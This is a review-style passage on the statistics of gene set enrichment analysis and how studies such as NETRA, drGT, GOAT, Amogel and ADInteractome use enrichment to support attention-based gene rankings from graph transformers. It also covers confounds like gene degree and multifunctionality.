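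A background can also be too small. Ziemann and colleagues found that some programs silently remove every background gene that has no annotation in the chosen database, which makes real enrichment look weaker. Keeping these genes increased the number of significant sets by 31 to 94 per cent in six of seven datasets. In the seventh, the number of significant GO terms rose from 8 to 54.

### Testing thousands of gene sets

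Researchers rarely test only one gene set. Version 7.4 of MSigDB has 32,284, according to *Urgent need for consistent standards in functional enrichment analysis* (Wijesooriya, Jadaan and colleagues, 2022). Testing all of them at a significance threshold of 0.05 would produce about 1,600 false positives if the ranking were random. Bora and colleagues showed the same effect with lists of 1,000 random genes, which had an average of 10.4 significant Reactome pathways each at a threshold of 0.01. Correction for multiple testing reduced the average to 0.02.

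The usual correction, the Benjamini–Hochberg method, controls the false discovery rate (FDR). It ranks the p-values from smallest to largest, then essentially multiplies each by the number of tests and divides by its rank. If the pathway with a p-value of 0.00003 has the smallest of 1,000 p-values, its corrected value is 0.03. With 10,000 tests, it would be 0.3 and no longer significant. Some programs leave out gene sets that share no gene with the selected list, which understates the number of tests and makes the FDR look too low. Ziemann and colleagues found that this matters most for lists of fewer than 500 genes, and lists of top attention genes are often much shorter.

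### Gene set enrichment analysis

If the cut-off is the top 100 genes, over-representation analysis treats the first and hundredth genes alike and ignores the 101st, even if its score is almost the same as the hundredth's. *Ten Years of Pathway Analysis* lists both the arbitrary cut-off and the failure to use the sizes of the scores among the method's main limitations.

Gene set enrichment analysis (GSEA) uses the whole ranking. Subramanian and colleagues developed it for experiments that compare two groups of samples, such as muscle tissue from people with and without diabetes. In the diabetes data, the genes for oxidative phosphorylation, a process that supplies cells with energy, were only about 20 per cent less active on average in diabetics. GSEA detected this difference with an FDR of 0.04, while an overlap test missed it (FDR 0.50).

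GSEA starts with a list of genes in order of their scores and goes through it from the top. A running sum rises at every gene that belongs to the set and falls at every gene that does not. After $i$ genes it equals

$$R(i) = \sum_{\substack{j \le i \\ j \in S}} \frac{|r_j|^w}{\sum_{m \in S}|r_m|^w} \;-\; \sum_{\substack{j \le i \\ j \notin S}} \frac{1}{N-K}$$

where $S$ is the gene set, $r_j$ is the score of the gene in position $j$, and $w$ determines how much the size of the score matters. The default is $w = 1$. The rises add up to 1 and so do the falls, so the running sum always returns to zero at the end of the list. The enrichment score is its largest deviation from zero.

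Suppose a list of ten genes contains three members of a set, in positions 1, 3 and 6, with scores of 6, 3 and 1. The running sum rises by 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 at these genes and falls by 1/7, or about 0.14, at each of the other seven. It is 0.60 after the first gene, 0.46 after the second and 0.76 after the third, which is its maximum and therefore the enrichment score. The two members up to this point form the leading edge, the part of the set that produces the score. Without weighting ($w = 0$), each member raises the sum by a third, so the maximum is 0.57 at the sixth gene and the leading edge includes all three members.

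GSEA tests whether a score is unusually high by comparing it with scores from permuted data. The original method shuffles the samples' group labels, ranks the genes again, and recalculates the score, usually 1,000 times. The p-value is the share of permuted scores with the same sign that are at least as extreme as the real one.

GSEA then divides the enrichment score by the average permuted score of the same sign to get the normalized enrichment score (NES), which can be compared across gene sets of different sizes. If a set scores 0.6 and its permuted scores average 0.3, its NES is 2. NETRA's NES for the Alzheimer's genes was about 3.9, meaning their enrichment score was about 3.9 times the average permuted score.

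Finally, GSEA estimates the false discovery rate (FDR) by pooling the permuted scores of all gene sets and comparing them with the real scores. If 1 per cent of the positive permuted scores reach a normalized enrichment score (NES) of 2, but 10 per cent of the positive real scores do, the FDR at that level is $0.01/0.10 = 0.1$. About one in ten gene sets at or above that level is likely to be a false positive.

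The main argument for GSEA is that it misses fewer real effects. In simulations with known answers, Ziemann and colleagues found that fgsea, a fast version of GSEA, detected 64 per cent more of the altered gene sets than a correctly implemented over-representation test, with similar precision. These simulations altered the activity of whole gene sets, so they test how well the method finds changes in gene expression, but not whether it can identify the genes that a neural network relied on.

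### Attention totals are never negative

In an experiment that compares patients with controls, genes that are more active in patients have positive scores, less active genes have negative scores, and unaffected genes are in the middle with weights close to zero. Incoming attention has no natural zero, and the genes at the bottom of the list are those that received the least attention. A negative enrichment score therefore means that a gene set received little attention, not that its genes are less active in patients.

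Positive scores also raise the enrichment score expected by chance. Suppose the top tenth of the genes receive 40 per cent of all attention. In a large random gene set, the top tenth would then account for about 40 per cent of the rises but only 10 per cent of the falls, giving a running sum of about 0.3 without any enrichment. The permuted scores contain the same shift, so the NES and the p-value account for it. The raw enrichment score does not, so a value of 0.3 that might suggest enrichment in a two-group experiment could be due to chance here.

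If nearly all permuted scores are positive, the program has few negative scores to compare with that of a set near the bottom. According to the GSEA website's FAQ, the program cannot calculate an NES if no permuted scores have the relevant sign. A one-sided test that looks only for sets near the top avoids this problem. In the forum thread *GSEA after MACS2 peak calling for ChIP-seq; want positive enrichment only*, a user asks why a ranking with only positive scores produces negative enrichment. A respondent mentions the one-sided test in fgsea but adds that its results differ little from those of the standard approach.

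The right weighting is less clear, because the attention formula does not determine whether to subtract the average from every attention total. Doing so would leave the ranking unchanged but would change the enrichment scores, because genes of average attention would get almost no weight. The GSEA website recommends setting $w = 0$ if the size of the scores has no direct biological meaning, which seems the safer choice for attention totals.

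### Two null hypotheses

A small p-value is evidence against a null hypothesis, so its meaning depends on which hypothesis is tested. Goeman and Bühlmann (2007), in *Analyzing gene expression data in terms of gene sets*, distinguish two null hypotheses. The competitive null hypothesis is that genes in the set differ between the groups no more often than genes outside it. The self-contained null hypothesis is that no genes in the set differ between the groups.

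If half of all genes differ between tumours and healthy tissue, a pathway in which half of the genes differ contradicts the self-contained hypothesis but is compatible with the competitive one. Self-contained tests therefore usually detect more gene sets, but in a comparison like this nearly every set may be significant. Competitive tests, including over-representation analysis, detect only sets whose genes differ more than other genes do.

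For an attention ranking, the competitive hypothesis is that the genes in the set rank no higher than the other genes in the graph. A self-contained hypothesis is hard to formulate because no attention total marks a gene as unused. Even an untrained model gives some attention to every gene with neighbours. Enrichment can therefore show that a pathway received more attention than the others, but not that the model used it.

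### Permuting samples or genes

Goeman and Bühlmann also distinguish tests by what each treats as the random sample. If a test permutes samples, its p-value indicates whether the result would be likely to recur with new patients. A test that permutes genes treats the genes as random draws, so its p-value indicates whether the result would be likely to recur with new genes and the same patients, which is not how biologists repeat experiments. Goeman and Bühlmann cite a method whose developers claimed it could produce "statistically meaningful results without any experimental replication". This is true if genes are treated as the random sample, because thousands of genes then count as thousands of observations, even if they all come from a single pair of patients.

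To permute samples for a disease classifier like Ali's, a researcher would have to shuffle the diagnoses, retrain the network and add up its attention weights again, so a thousand permutations would take a thousand training runs. Shuffling the diagnoses only after training takes less computation, but the network has already learned from the real ones, so this works only for patients who were not in the training data. NETRA was trained to predict edges, so it has no diagnoses to shuffle. In most cases, then, researchers can permute only the finished list of genes.

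Permuting the list assigns genes to sets at random, which treats each gene's position as independent of the others. But the expression levels of genes in the same pathway often rise and fall together. Genes with similar expression tend to start with similar feature vectors, which produce similar keys, so a node connected to several of them tends to give them similar weights. As a result, these genes tend to rank close together.

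As an extreme case, suppose the 10,000 genes in the earlier example come in groups of ten that always rank together. The top 100 then consists of ten of the 1,000 groups, and the pathway consists of 20. The expected overlap is still two genes, but an overlap of ten or more now requires only one of the pathway's groups to reach the top 100. The probability of this is about 18 per cent, but the hypergeometric formula still gives 0.003 per cent because it counts the group's ten genes as ten independent successes.

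Goeman and Bühlmann measured the effect in simulated experiments with 20 subjects and 10,000 genes, none of which truly differed between the groups. They varied the correlation between genes in the same set and recorded how often the hypergeometric test called a set significant. If the test were valid, the share of significant sets would not exceed the significance threshold.

| Correlation within sets | Threshold 0.05 | Threshold 0.001 | Threshold 0.00001 |
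|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.032 | 0.00058 | 0.000006 |
| 0.2 | 0.038 | 0.0013 | 0.00004 |
| 0.3 | 0.058 | 0.0070 | 0.0012 |
| 0.5 | 0.12 | 0.049 | 0.024 |
| 0.7 | 0.15 | 0.097 | 0.067 |

With a correlation of 0.5, false positives at the strictest of these thresholds were 2,400 times as common as they should have been. Correction for multiple testing relies on very small p-values, which correlation distorts most.

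The simulated sets all had the same correlation, which is unrealistic. Gatti, Barry and colleagues (2010), in *Heading Down the Wrong Pathway*, therefore used 202 real datasets from humans and mice. They shuffled the sample labels in each dataset 10,000 times, so that any significant gene set had to be a false positive. With a strict correction, at most 5 per cent of the shuffles should have produced a false positive, but with a test that assumed independent genes, the rate was often above 50 per cent and sometimes above 80. Permuting samples brought the rate back to the intended level.

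Weak correlations are enough to cause this, because they add up over a large set. If $m$ scores have an average correlation of $\rho$, the variance of their sum is $1 + (m-1)\rho$ times what it would be for independent scores. For 100 genes with an average correlation of 0.05, this is almost six times. Gatti and colleagues also found that correlation within a gene set stays much the same across experiments. The same sets therefore tend to produce false positives repeatedly, which a researcher could easily mistake for independent confirmation.

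These experiments measured changes in gene expression, and the size of the error may be different for attention rankings. But in both cases the gene permutation test assumes that genes are independent. Subramanian and colleagues call the test "not strictly accurate" because it can produce false positives, though they consider it useful for generating hypotheses. The GSEA user guide recommends permuting samples whenever each group has at least seven. It suggests following up results with an FDR below 25 per cent for sample permutation, but using a stricter limit, such as 5 per cent, for gene permutation. The stricter limit removes some false positives, but the test still treats the genes as independent.

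### How often published analyses go wrong

The largest problems in practice are more basic. Wijesooriya and colleagues drew a random sample of open-access articles from 2019 and examined 235 enrichment analyses in 186 of them. Of the 197 analyses that used over-representation analysis, only 8 (4 per cent) described an appropriate background. Of the 221 that performed a statistical test, 119 (54 per cent) reported a correction for multiple testing, and the researchers counted 94 (43 per cent) as lacking one. Only 35 of the 235 analyses (15 per cent) were free of major problems.

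Most of the articles with background failures did not define a background at all, so some of the researchers may have used the right one. Many probably did not, because researchers commonly run the test by pasting a list of genes into a website, and Schuster de Oliveira and colleagues note that such tools often use the whole genome by default. When Wijesooriya and colleagues switched to the whole-genome background in seven gene expression datasets, on average only 44 per cent of the gene sets that were significant with at least one of the two backgrounds were significant with both.

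GSEA doesn't require choosing a background for a short gene list, but more than half of the GSEA analyses in the survey did not report important settings, such as whether samples or genes were permuted. Without this information, readers cannot judge how reliable an FDR of 0.05 is.

Wijesooriya and colleagues extended the survey to 1,630 analyses and found almost no relation between quality and the journal's rank or the number of citations. The survey shows that peer review often fails to catch these errors. It can't show how common they are in studies of attention, because it covers only open-access articles that mention enrichment or pathway analysis in their searchable text, and it predates most work with graph transformers.

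### The model is not an input

Over-representation analysis uses four numbers: the size of the background, the size of the gene set, the length of the selected list and the number of genes in both the set and the list. GSEA on a finished ranking uses the genes, their scores and the gene set. Neither calculation uses the model's parameters, predictions or accuracy, and no correction to the analysis can remove this limit.

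Two classifiers with the same attention scores therefore get the same enrichment score, p-value and FDR, even if ablating the top genes ruins the predictions of only one of them. The same list written down from memory by a biologist would also get these results.

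## How published studies use enrichment to support attention rankings

Enrichment analysis uses only the finished ranking, so its value as evidence depends on how a study produced that ranking and what it compared the result with. Only some published studies train the model to recognise a disease, and only a few compare attention with another way of ranking the same genes.

### Ranking Alzheimer's genes by attention

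Teji and colleagues make such a comparison for NETRA, their graph transformer for Alzheimer's disease. They took its consensus network from an earlier study, in which researchers had applied eight inference algorithms to three kinds of gene expression data and added protein interactions from the STRING database and similarities between Gene Ontology annotations. The earlier researchers then merged the resulting fifteen networks by diffusion, which repeatedly spreads edge weights through the network so that edges supported by several sources become stronger and isolated ones weaken.

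Each gene's input vector is the sum of three parts. The first is a compressed version of the gene's expression. The second comes from a BERT model that Teji and colleagues trained on random walks through the expression-based networks, with genes in place of words. The third describes the gene's position in the consensus network. The model therefore receives network structure through the second and third parts, as well as through the edges along which it computes attention.

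The model learns to reconstruct this network, not to predict a diagnosis, so its ranking depends on Alzheimer's disease only through the choice of expression data. Teji and colleagues do not report running the same procedure on healthy brain tissue, which would show how much of the ranking is specific to the disease.

NETRA scores a gene by summing its incoming attention. This score tends to rise with the gene's degree, so conventional measures of network position are the right comparison. Teji and colleagues ranked the genes by four such measures, including eigenvector centrality and betweenness, and used GSEA to test each ranking for enrichment of KEGG's Alzheimer's pathway. A gene has high eigenvector centrality if its neighbours do too, and high betweenness if many shortest paths run through it.

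| Ranking | NES for the Alzheimer's pathway |
|---|---|
| NETRA | 3.9 |
| PageRank | 2.36 |
| Degree | 2.08 |
| Eigenvector centrality | 1.95 |
| Betweenness | 1.4 |

Teji and colleagues conclude that attention captures disease biology better than network position alone. However, NETRA's false discovery rate was about $1.5 \times 10^{-28}$ and PageRank's was slightly lower, so by this measure the evidence for enrichment was at least as strong for PageRank.

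The two measures can disagree because the NES divides the enrichment score by its average under permutation, and that average depends on how the gene scores are distributed. If a few hubs account for most of the total score, random gene sets might average 0.4. Because an enrichment score cannot exceed 1, no pathway could then have an NES above 2.5, however well the ranking orders the genes. Taking the logarithm of the scores makes their distribution more even without changing the order. If random sets then average 0.2, the maximum NES rises to 5.

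Teji and colleagues describe NETRA's score in this analysis as a log2 score but don't mention a log2 transformation for the other four rankings. If they transformed only NETRA's scores, that could explain some of the gap between 3.9 and 2.36.

The NETRA paper's results show that NES values mean little when compared across different kinds of scores. The paper also ranks the genes with an SIR model, which simulates the spread of an infection through the network. The top pathway in that ranking had an NES of only 1.318 but an FDR of about 0.0001. The Alzheimer's pathway did not appear in the SIR results, which favours NETRA without relying on a comparison of NES values.

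Teji and colleagues also argue that NETRA does more than pick out hubs. They grouped the genes by the similarity of their learned vectors and found the top 15 genes spread over several groups. But each group can have its own hubs, so the top genes could still all be hubs. The paper does not report the correlation between NETRA's scores and degree, which would be a more direct test.

### Ribosomes, tubulins and chromosome 12

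The Alzheimer's pathway was not the most significant result in NETRA's ranking. The table gives the FDRs Teji and colleagues report for some of the leading KEGG pathways.

| KEGG pathway | FDR |
|---|---|
| Ribosome | $1.55 \times 10^{-31}$ |
| Neurodegeneration, multiple diseases | $1.43 \times 10^{-30}$ |
| Alzheimer's disease | $1.54 \times 10^{-28}$ |
| Prion disease | $1.65 \times 10^{-28}$ |
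| Amyotrophic lateral sclerosis | $2.85 \times 10^{-28}$ |
| Parkinson's disease | $4.94 \times 10^{-27}$ |
| Huntington's disease | $6.07 \times 10^{-24}$ |

The ribosome makes proteins in every cell. Alzheimer's disease and prion disease are nearly tied, so the same ranking would have supported a paper on prion disease equally well. Pathways for cancer, COVID-19, hepatitis B and *Salmonella* infection were also significant. Teji and colleagues attribute this to mechanisms that the diseases share, such as cell death, protein quality control and inflammation. They may be right, but these mechanisms are so general that they would fit almost any disease.

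A simpler explanation is that the pathways share genes. Teji and colleagues found that the genes producing the enrichment of the five neurodegenerative diseases have a common core, in particular the tubulin genes TUBA1A, TUBA1B, TUBA1C, TUBB and TUBB2A. Of all the genes in either the Alzheimer's or the prion disease group, 54 per cent were in both. Tubulins form microtubules, which give cells their shape and act as tracks for transport along nerve fibres. Damage to this transport contributes to neurodegeneration, but nearly all cells need tubulin, and a high rank for tubulin genes raises the scores of all five diseases at once.

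The same tubulin genes probably explain many of the results for the top 40 genes. Besides the neurodegenerative diseases, Teji and colleagues found that KEGG's maps for phagosomes, gap junctions, motor proteins and pathogenic *E. coli* infection were over-represented. KEGG includes tubulin genes in all four maps, so these are probably not four separate findings.

Teji and colleagues also report that four of the top 40 genes lie in chr12q13, a band of chromosome 12 that two genetic studies have linked to late-onset Alzheimer's disease. They take this as evidence that attention weights capture the genetics of the disease. Three of the four are very likely the tubulin genes TUBA1B, TUBA1A and TUBA1C, which are side by side in this band, within about 147,000 DNA bases. The tubulin genes TUBB and TUBB2A are on chromosome 6.

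The three neighbouring tubulin genes have very similar sequences and functions, so a model that ranks one of them highly is likely to rank the others highly too. A test for over-representation of a chromosome band still counts them as three independent hits. The band is also more than ten million bases long and contains hundreds of genes, so a genetic signal somewhere in it does not implicate the tubulins.

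The chromosome result therefore adds little to the pathway result, since ranking one family of genes highly can produce both. NETRA's enrichment does show that its ranking is far from random and favours genes that KEGG links to neurodegeneration. A laboratory could reasonably use the ranking to choose candidate genes. The enrichment is much weaker evidence that the model distinguishes Alzheimer's disease from other conditions, which it was not trained to do.

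### Recovering drug targets that were already in the graph

A model that predicts how cancer cells respond to drugs can be checked against more specific biological knowledge, because researchers know which proteins many drugs act on. Inoue and colleagues used this knowledge to check drGT, whose graph contains drugs, cell lines and genes. An edge between a drug and a cell line records the measured response, and an edge between a cell line and a gene records high expression. The model learns to predict missing responses. Inoue and colleagues rank genes for a drug using only that drug's attention weights.

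Inoue and colleagues analysed 976 drugs and kept the five highest-ranked genes for each, giving 4,880 drug–gene pairs. These pairs included 211 of the 572 drug targets known for this dataset, or 36.9 per cent. In their abstract, they describe this figure as the share of predicted links that match known ones, but that share is 211 of 4,880, or 4.3 per cent. The low share is not necessarily a failure, since only 191 of the drugs had any known target in the database the researchers used.

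Five random picks per drug from the 2,489 genes would find only about one of the 572 targets, far fewer than the 211 found, but the known targets were already edges in the input graph. Inoue and colleagues hid the responses that the model had to predict but left the drug–gene edges in place for training and testing. For the attention analysis, they also connected each drug to all the remaining genes, giving these edges a value of 0.5 and known targets a value of 1. The model uses this value directly when it calculates the attention weights, so the right answers were labelled in its input.

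They say openly that they aimed to predict responses from known biology, not to infer drug targets, and they label the known links in a figure as input training data. An earlier version, *drGAT* (Inoue, Lee and colleagues, 2024), already had such edges. There they asked whether the model "retained" known relationships, and found that TOP1, the target of the cancer drugs irinotecan and topotecan, still had a high weight for both. "Retained" is a better description than "recovered", because the result shows that training did not teach the model to ignore the known targets. The 361 targets that did not reach the top five are therefore more surprising than those that did, although a drug with more than five targets could not have all of them there.

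Drug-gene pairs that were not in the input are a fairer test. Inoue and colleagues searched PubMed, a database of biomedical literature, for abstracts that mention both the drug and the gene, and found at least one for 182 of the 4,669 new pairs (3.9 per cent). They then added DeepPurpose, a separate model that predicts whether a drug binds a protein. It could assess 3,826 of the new pairs. Of these, 2,436 (63.67 per cent, the figure the study highlights) had support from PubMed or DeepPurpose.

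| Support for the 3,826 new pairs | Pairs |
|---|---|
| DeepPurpose only | 2,263 |
| PubMed only | 71 |
| Both | 102 |
| Neither | 1,390 |

DeepPurpose is the only source of support for about 93 per cent of the supported pairs. The strength of this evidence depends on how often DeepPurpose would also support a random drug–gene pair, which Inoue and colleagues do not report. The result would be impressive if that rate were 10 per cent, but almost meaningless if it were 60 per cent. The overall rate of support, including known targets, was about 66 per cent for kinase inhibitors and 60 per cent for drugs that target DNA. This similarity is a reason for caution because many drugs in the second group act on DNA itself rather than by binding a protein.

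Some individual pairs are more convincing. The model ranked the gene DDR2 highly for vemurafenib, a melanoma drug designed to block a different protein, BRAF. A laboratory study had found that vemurafenib reduces DDR2's activity to less than 30 per cent. This link was not an input edge, so the ranking agrees with outside evidence. However, the pair is one of a handful that Inoue and colleagues chose to discuss from thousands.

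Other genes rank high for suspiciously many drugs. Inoue and colleagues examined five kinase inhibitors closely, and SLC43A3 was in the top five genes for four of them. Two of these four drugs, erlotinib and gefitinib, block the same protein, EGFR, but the other two have different main targets. Inoue and colleagues suggest that SLC43A3 may contribute to the response to several drugs. Alternatively, its key vector may produce high attention weights from many drug nodes, whatever the drug does.

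The enrichment analysis tested each drug's top 100 genes against the 50 Hallmark gene sets of MSigDB, which represent broad processes such as inflammation or cell division. At a false discovery rate of 0.05, 768 of the 976 drugs had at least one enriched set. For drugs that damage DNA, the enriched sets included programmed cell death and the p53 pathway, which responds to DNA damage. For kinase inhibitors, they included KRAS signalling, which involves several kinases.

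These matches are plausible, but the test was easy to pass. A drug counted if just one of the 50 Hallmark sets was significant, and there are biological reasons to expect most of these sets for most cancer drugs. Inoue and colleagues also built the graph from known drug targets and the genes whose expression varies most between cancer cell lines. Such genes are likely to be over-represented in cancer-related sets before any model ranks them. In describing the test, they name the software and gene sets but not the background genes, so readers cannot tell how much of the enrichment comes from the choice of genes for the graph.

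### Choosing the genes before training

The choice of genes matters even more in studies that select them for their link to the disease. *GOAT* (Jeong, Koo and colleagues, 2023) looked for genes that distinguish eosinophilic asthma from other asthma. In eosinophilic asthma, white blood cells called eosinophils accumulate in the airways. The study used data on gene activity, DNA methylation, proteins and metabolites from 300 Korean patients.

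In one asthma study, researchers first identified proteins and metabolites that differed between two groups of patients. They gave the related genes scores in an interaction network and spread those scores along its edges (network propagation). Only the highest-scoring genes went into the graph transformer, which learned to predict each patient's type of asthma. Every gene the model could attend to was therefore already connected with the disease, either directly or through its neighbours in the network.

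They correct for degree by multiplying each attention weight by the number of neighbours of the gene that gives it, and select both genes of a pair if the result is above 1. Equal weights would give exactly 1 for every pair, whatever the degree, so a result above 1 means that the neighbour receives more than an equal share. For example, if a gene with four neighbours gives them weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the corrected values are 1.6, 1.2, 0.8 and 0.4, so the first two pairs pass.

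But the rule is very lenient as printed. The corrected values around any gene average 1, so at least one of them exceeds 1 unless all are equal. If the rule were applied literally, nearly every gene with two or more neighbours would qualify, and most of the selection would happen before the model computes any attention. A comparison in the study also shows that this earlier step matters. When Jeong and colleagues replaced network propagation with a simple selection of genes whose activity differed between the groups, the AUROC fell from 0.93 to 0.69. Selecting genes by differences in protein levels gave 0.92.

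Jeong and colleagues centre their biological argument on CTNNB1 and JUN, two genes whose proteins regulate other genes. An enrichment test identified both as likely regulators of the selected genes. They then tested groups of selected genes for over-representation of Gene Ontology terms and found no process common to the groups. When they combined the groups that CTNNB1 connects, suppression of cell death became a newly significant term. This fits earlier reports that CTNNB1 helps eosinophils accumulate. They found the same pattern for JUN.

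Regrouping the genes until a meaningful term appears is a reasonable way to arrive at a hypothesis, but it makes the p-value hard to interpret. Jeong and colleagues also stress that an analysis of gene activity alone would have missed the two genes, since neither differed significantly between the groups. However, both fell only narrowly short of significance, with corrected p-values of 0.059 and 0.073.

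GOAT's best evidence comes from prediction tests rather than enrichment. Jeong and colleagues divided the patients into ten parts, selected genes using nine, and tested on the tenth whether those genes predicted the type of asthma. On average, the selected genes predicted it better than those from four other methods. The comparison used a separate logistic regression, so it shows that the genes carry information about the disease, not that the graph transformer relied on them. Jeong and colleagues also report that performance dropped when they removed genes, which is more direct evidence of what a prediction depends on.

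Tan and colleagues selected genes for Amogel in a similar way. To classify breast and kidney cancers into subtypes, they first kept the features that differed most between subtypes. They then searched for combinations of high and low values that occur in one subtype, and connected genes in the same combination. They also added edges between genes that interact according to STRING or that share a KEGG pathway or a Gene Ontology term. Without this prior knowledge, accuracy on breast cancer fell from 86.3 to 83.3 per cent.

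The attention weights cover only the graph part of this model. A second network processes the same genes without the graph, and the classifier combines the outputs of both. A version without the graph part still reached 83.2 per cent, so a gene could strongly affect the prediction but receive little attention.

Tan and colleagues checked the ranking with DAVID, a website for enrichment analysis, using its collection of published links between genes and diseases. They state in their methods that they tested the top 100 genes, but refer to the top 200 in their results. For breast cancer, two gene sets were enriched 4.0-fold and 3.3-fold, with FDRs of 1.3 and 5.0 per cent. For kidney disease, the enrichment was 2.0-fold with an FDR of 6.5 per cent, above the usual limit of 5 per cent. They nevertheless describe the enrichment as strong for both cancers.

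The fold enrichment itself suggests a problem with the background. It compares the share of disease genes in the selected list with their share in the background. With the same symbols as in the hypergeometric formula,

$$\text{fold enrichment} = \frac{k/n}{K/N} \le \frac{N}{n}$$

because the list cannot contain more disease genes than the background does ($k \le K$). Tan and colleagues repeated the experiment five times, and the breast cancer graphs had between 379 and 448 nodes. If the background were the graph, a list of 200 genes could be enriched at most 448/200 = 2.24-fold. A list of 100 could reach 4.48-fold in the largest graph, but a value of 4.0 would require about nine in ten of the graph's breast cancer genes to be on it. DAVID counts only genes with an annotation, which could shift these limits somewhat. Still, the background was very probably much wider than the graph. The enrichment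 then largely confirms that genes chosen to separate breast cancer subtypes have links to breast cancer.

A check on other patients gives Amogel better support. Tan and colleagues used independent datasets to test whether the values of the ten highest-ranked genes for each cancer differed between subtypes. All ten did for breast cancer, as did five of the seven they could test for kidney cancer. The two exceptions were small RNAs that the model had ranked first and fourth, although the dataset for these had only 36 samples. The test shows that the genes' association with the subtypes extends beyond one dataset. It does not show that attention found the best genes, because Tan and colleagues did not test the lowest-ranked genes, which had passed the same selection for differences between subtypes.

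### Attention as a source of hypotheses

*ADInteractome* uses attention only to rank gene pairs as hypotheses, because attention weights can depend on how commonly cells express a gene, how much of the total attention goes to other genes, and the training task.

They trained one transformer for each of 18 types of neuron to tell whether a cell came from a donor with severe Alzheimer's changes or from one without any. The models receive only gene expression, with no interaction network, and each gene can attend to every other gene that the cell expresses. Agreement between attention and recorded interactions therefore cannot come from edges in the input, whereas it could with NETRA or drGT.

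The developers score a pair by averaging its attention over all heads and layers, and over all cells in which both genes are active, so a pair does not score higher just because it occurs in many cells. They also divide the raw attention scores by 3 before the softmax, which makes the weights more even. Raw scores of 2, 1 and 0 then give weights of 0.45, 0.32 and 0.23 instead of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so a single extreme score has less influence on the average.

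The enrichment test used pairs of genes instead of single genes. The reference set contains recorded interactions in which at least one partner has a known link to Alzheimer's disease. The attention ranking had a higher normalized enrichment score (NES) than rankings by co-expression, including one from a method designed for single-cell data. This comparison matters because a biologist would otherwise use co-expression to find such pairs in the same data.

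The developers also trained a simpler network without attention and scored the pairs from its connection weights. Its ranking was also more enriched than the conventional ones. The result supports the idea that trained networks contain information about gene interactions, but not that attention is special in this respect.

One gene, DLG2, stood out in the networks of top-ranked pairs for four of the five cell types the developers examined in detail. Its protein helps organise the receptors at synapses, the contacts between neurons. To test the DLG2 pairs on the trained model, the developers set the expression of all but a small base set of genes to zero, which lowered the accuracy. Then they restored both genes of one pair and measured how much the accuracy recovered.

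Accuracy rose in 22 of the 33 reported combinations of pair and cell type, stayed the same in four and fell in seven. The largest gain was 3.4 percentage points, for DLG2 with the receptor gene GRIA3. Restoring random pairs as a control lowered accuracy on average. The difference between the selected and random pairs was significant in two of the four cell types and had the same direction in the other two.

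Unlike enrichment, this experiment measures the model's output, so it provides some evidence about what the predictions depend on. It does not establish that the two genes interact. Restoring a pair could help because one of its genes is informative by itself, and the developers do not report restoring each gene alone. Nearly emptied cells are also very different from the cells the model was trained on.

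The developers call the experiment a "model-based sanity check" because they used the same model to propose the pairs and to evaluate them. They also acknowledge that they did not fully control for differences between donors. Every cell has its donor's disease label, and the data come from 42 donors with the disease and only nine without. Anything else that distinguishes those nine people could help the model classify their cells, and the genes involved could rank highly for that reason.

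## How enrichment can arise without the model having learned the biology

A gene may rank highly by attention and belong to a disease pathway for the same reason, such as having many connections, even if the model has learned nothing about the disease. Pathway knowledge can also enter a model before training and reappear in its ranking. In both cases the enrichment is statistically real, so using a correct background gene set and a strict false discovery rate threshold may not remove it.

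### Genes with many functions

Some genes appear in hundreds of gene sets and others in only one or two. Gillis and Pavlidis (2011), in *The Impact of Multifunctional Genes on "Guilt by Association" Analysis*, studied how this imbalance affects methods that predict a gene's functions from its neighbours in a network. They call a gene multifunctional if the Gene Ontology (GO) assigns it to many groups, and score gene $g$ as

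$$M_g = \sum_{i:\, g \in S_i} \frac{1}{n_i\,(N - n_i)}$$

The sum covers all GO groups $S_i$ that contain the gene, where $n_i$ is the number of genes in $S_i$ and $N$ is the total number of genes. Every group adds to the score, and smaller groups add more.

Gillis and Pavlidis ranked all genes once by this score and used the same ranking to predict the members of every GO group. If gene A belongs to 100 groups and gene B to only one, ranking A above B is right far more often than wrong. The mean AUROC was 0.90 across 10,127 groups of 20 to 1,000 genes. They point out that this figure is circular, because the ranking comes from the annotations it predicts. But any ranking that resembles it will also seem to predict gene functions.

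Ranking genes by degree can produce enrichment. In a human protein interaction network, degree alone reached a mean AUROC of 0.63 for GO groups and 0.65 for KEGG pathways. GeneMANIA, a program that uses the network's actual edges, reached 0.70 and 0.73. Degree therefore gave about two thirds of GeneMANIA's improvement over chance. The two methods also tended to perform well on the same gene sets, with correlations of 0.95 for GO and 0.97 for KEGG.

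The multifunctionality ranking also predicted candidate genes for four brain disorders. The table compares its AUROC with GeneMANIA's on the protein interaction network.

| Disease | Multifunctionality ranking | GeneMANIA |
|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's disease | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| Schizophrenia | 0.73 | 0.69 |
| Parkinson's disease | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| Autism | 0.71 | 0.67 |

The first column comes from one ranked list of genes, used for all four diseases. Nobody adapted it to Alzheimer's disease, yet it picked out the Alzheimer's candidates better than GeneMANIA did. Across 4,069 gene sets from OMIM, a catalogue of genetic disorders, the same list had a mean AUROC of 0.76. This may be partly because research on a disease gene also adds to its GO annotations. An attention ranking that merely favours well-annotated genes could show enrichment for Alzheimer's disease in the same way.

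The problem also affects the top of the list, where most studies look for candidates. On average, 3.8 per cent of GeneMANIA's 50 highest-ranked genes for a GO group belonged to that group, 14 times as many as expected by chance. A single fixed list, optimised for this measure, reached 4.7 per cent. GeneMANIA did better on the area under the precision–recall curve (0.10 versus 0.037), which weights correct genes at the very top more heavily. The edges therefore seem to add information, though Gillis and Pavlidis suspect that a few highly multifunctional genes account for most of the high values on this measure.

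### Connections, expression and research effort

In a sparse graph transformer, incoming attention tends to rise with degree even before training. Because hubs also tend to have more annotations, an untrained model can produce an enriched ranking. Even a weak link between degree and annotation can be enough. In a network of genes with correlated expression, Gillis and Pavlidis found a rank correlation of only 0.28 between a gene's degree and its number of GO groups, but degree still predicted group membership with a mean AUROC of 0.58.

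High expression can raise a gene's attention directly. Suppose a model multiplies each gene's learned vector by its expression level to form the input. If a gene has a raw attention score of 0.5 at level 1, its score at level 4 is 2, and the softmax gives it about 4.5 times as much weight relative to the other genes. If the raw score were negative, higher expression would reduce the gene's weight. Standardising the expression values removes this difference in scale, but not the difference in measurement noise. A gene with an average count of 4 RNA molecules per sample has a random counting error of about 50 per cent, compared with about 5 per cent for a gene with an average of 400.

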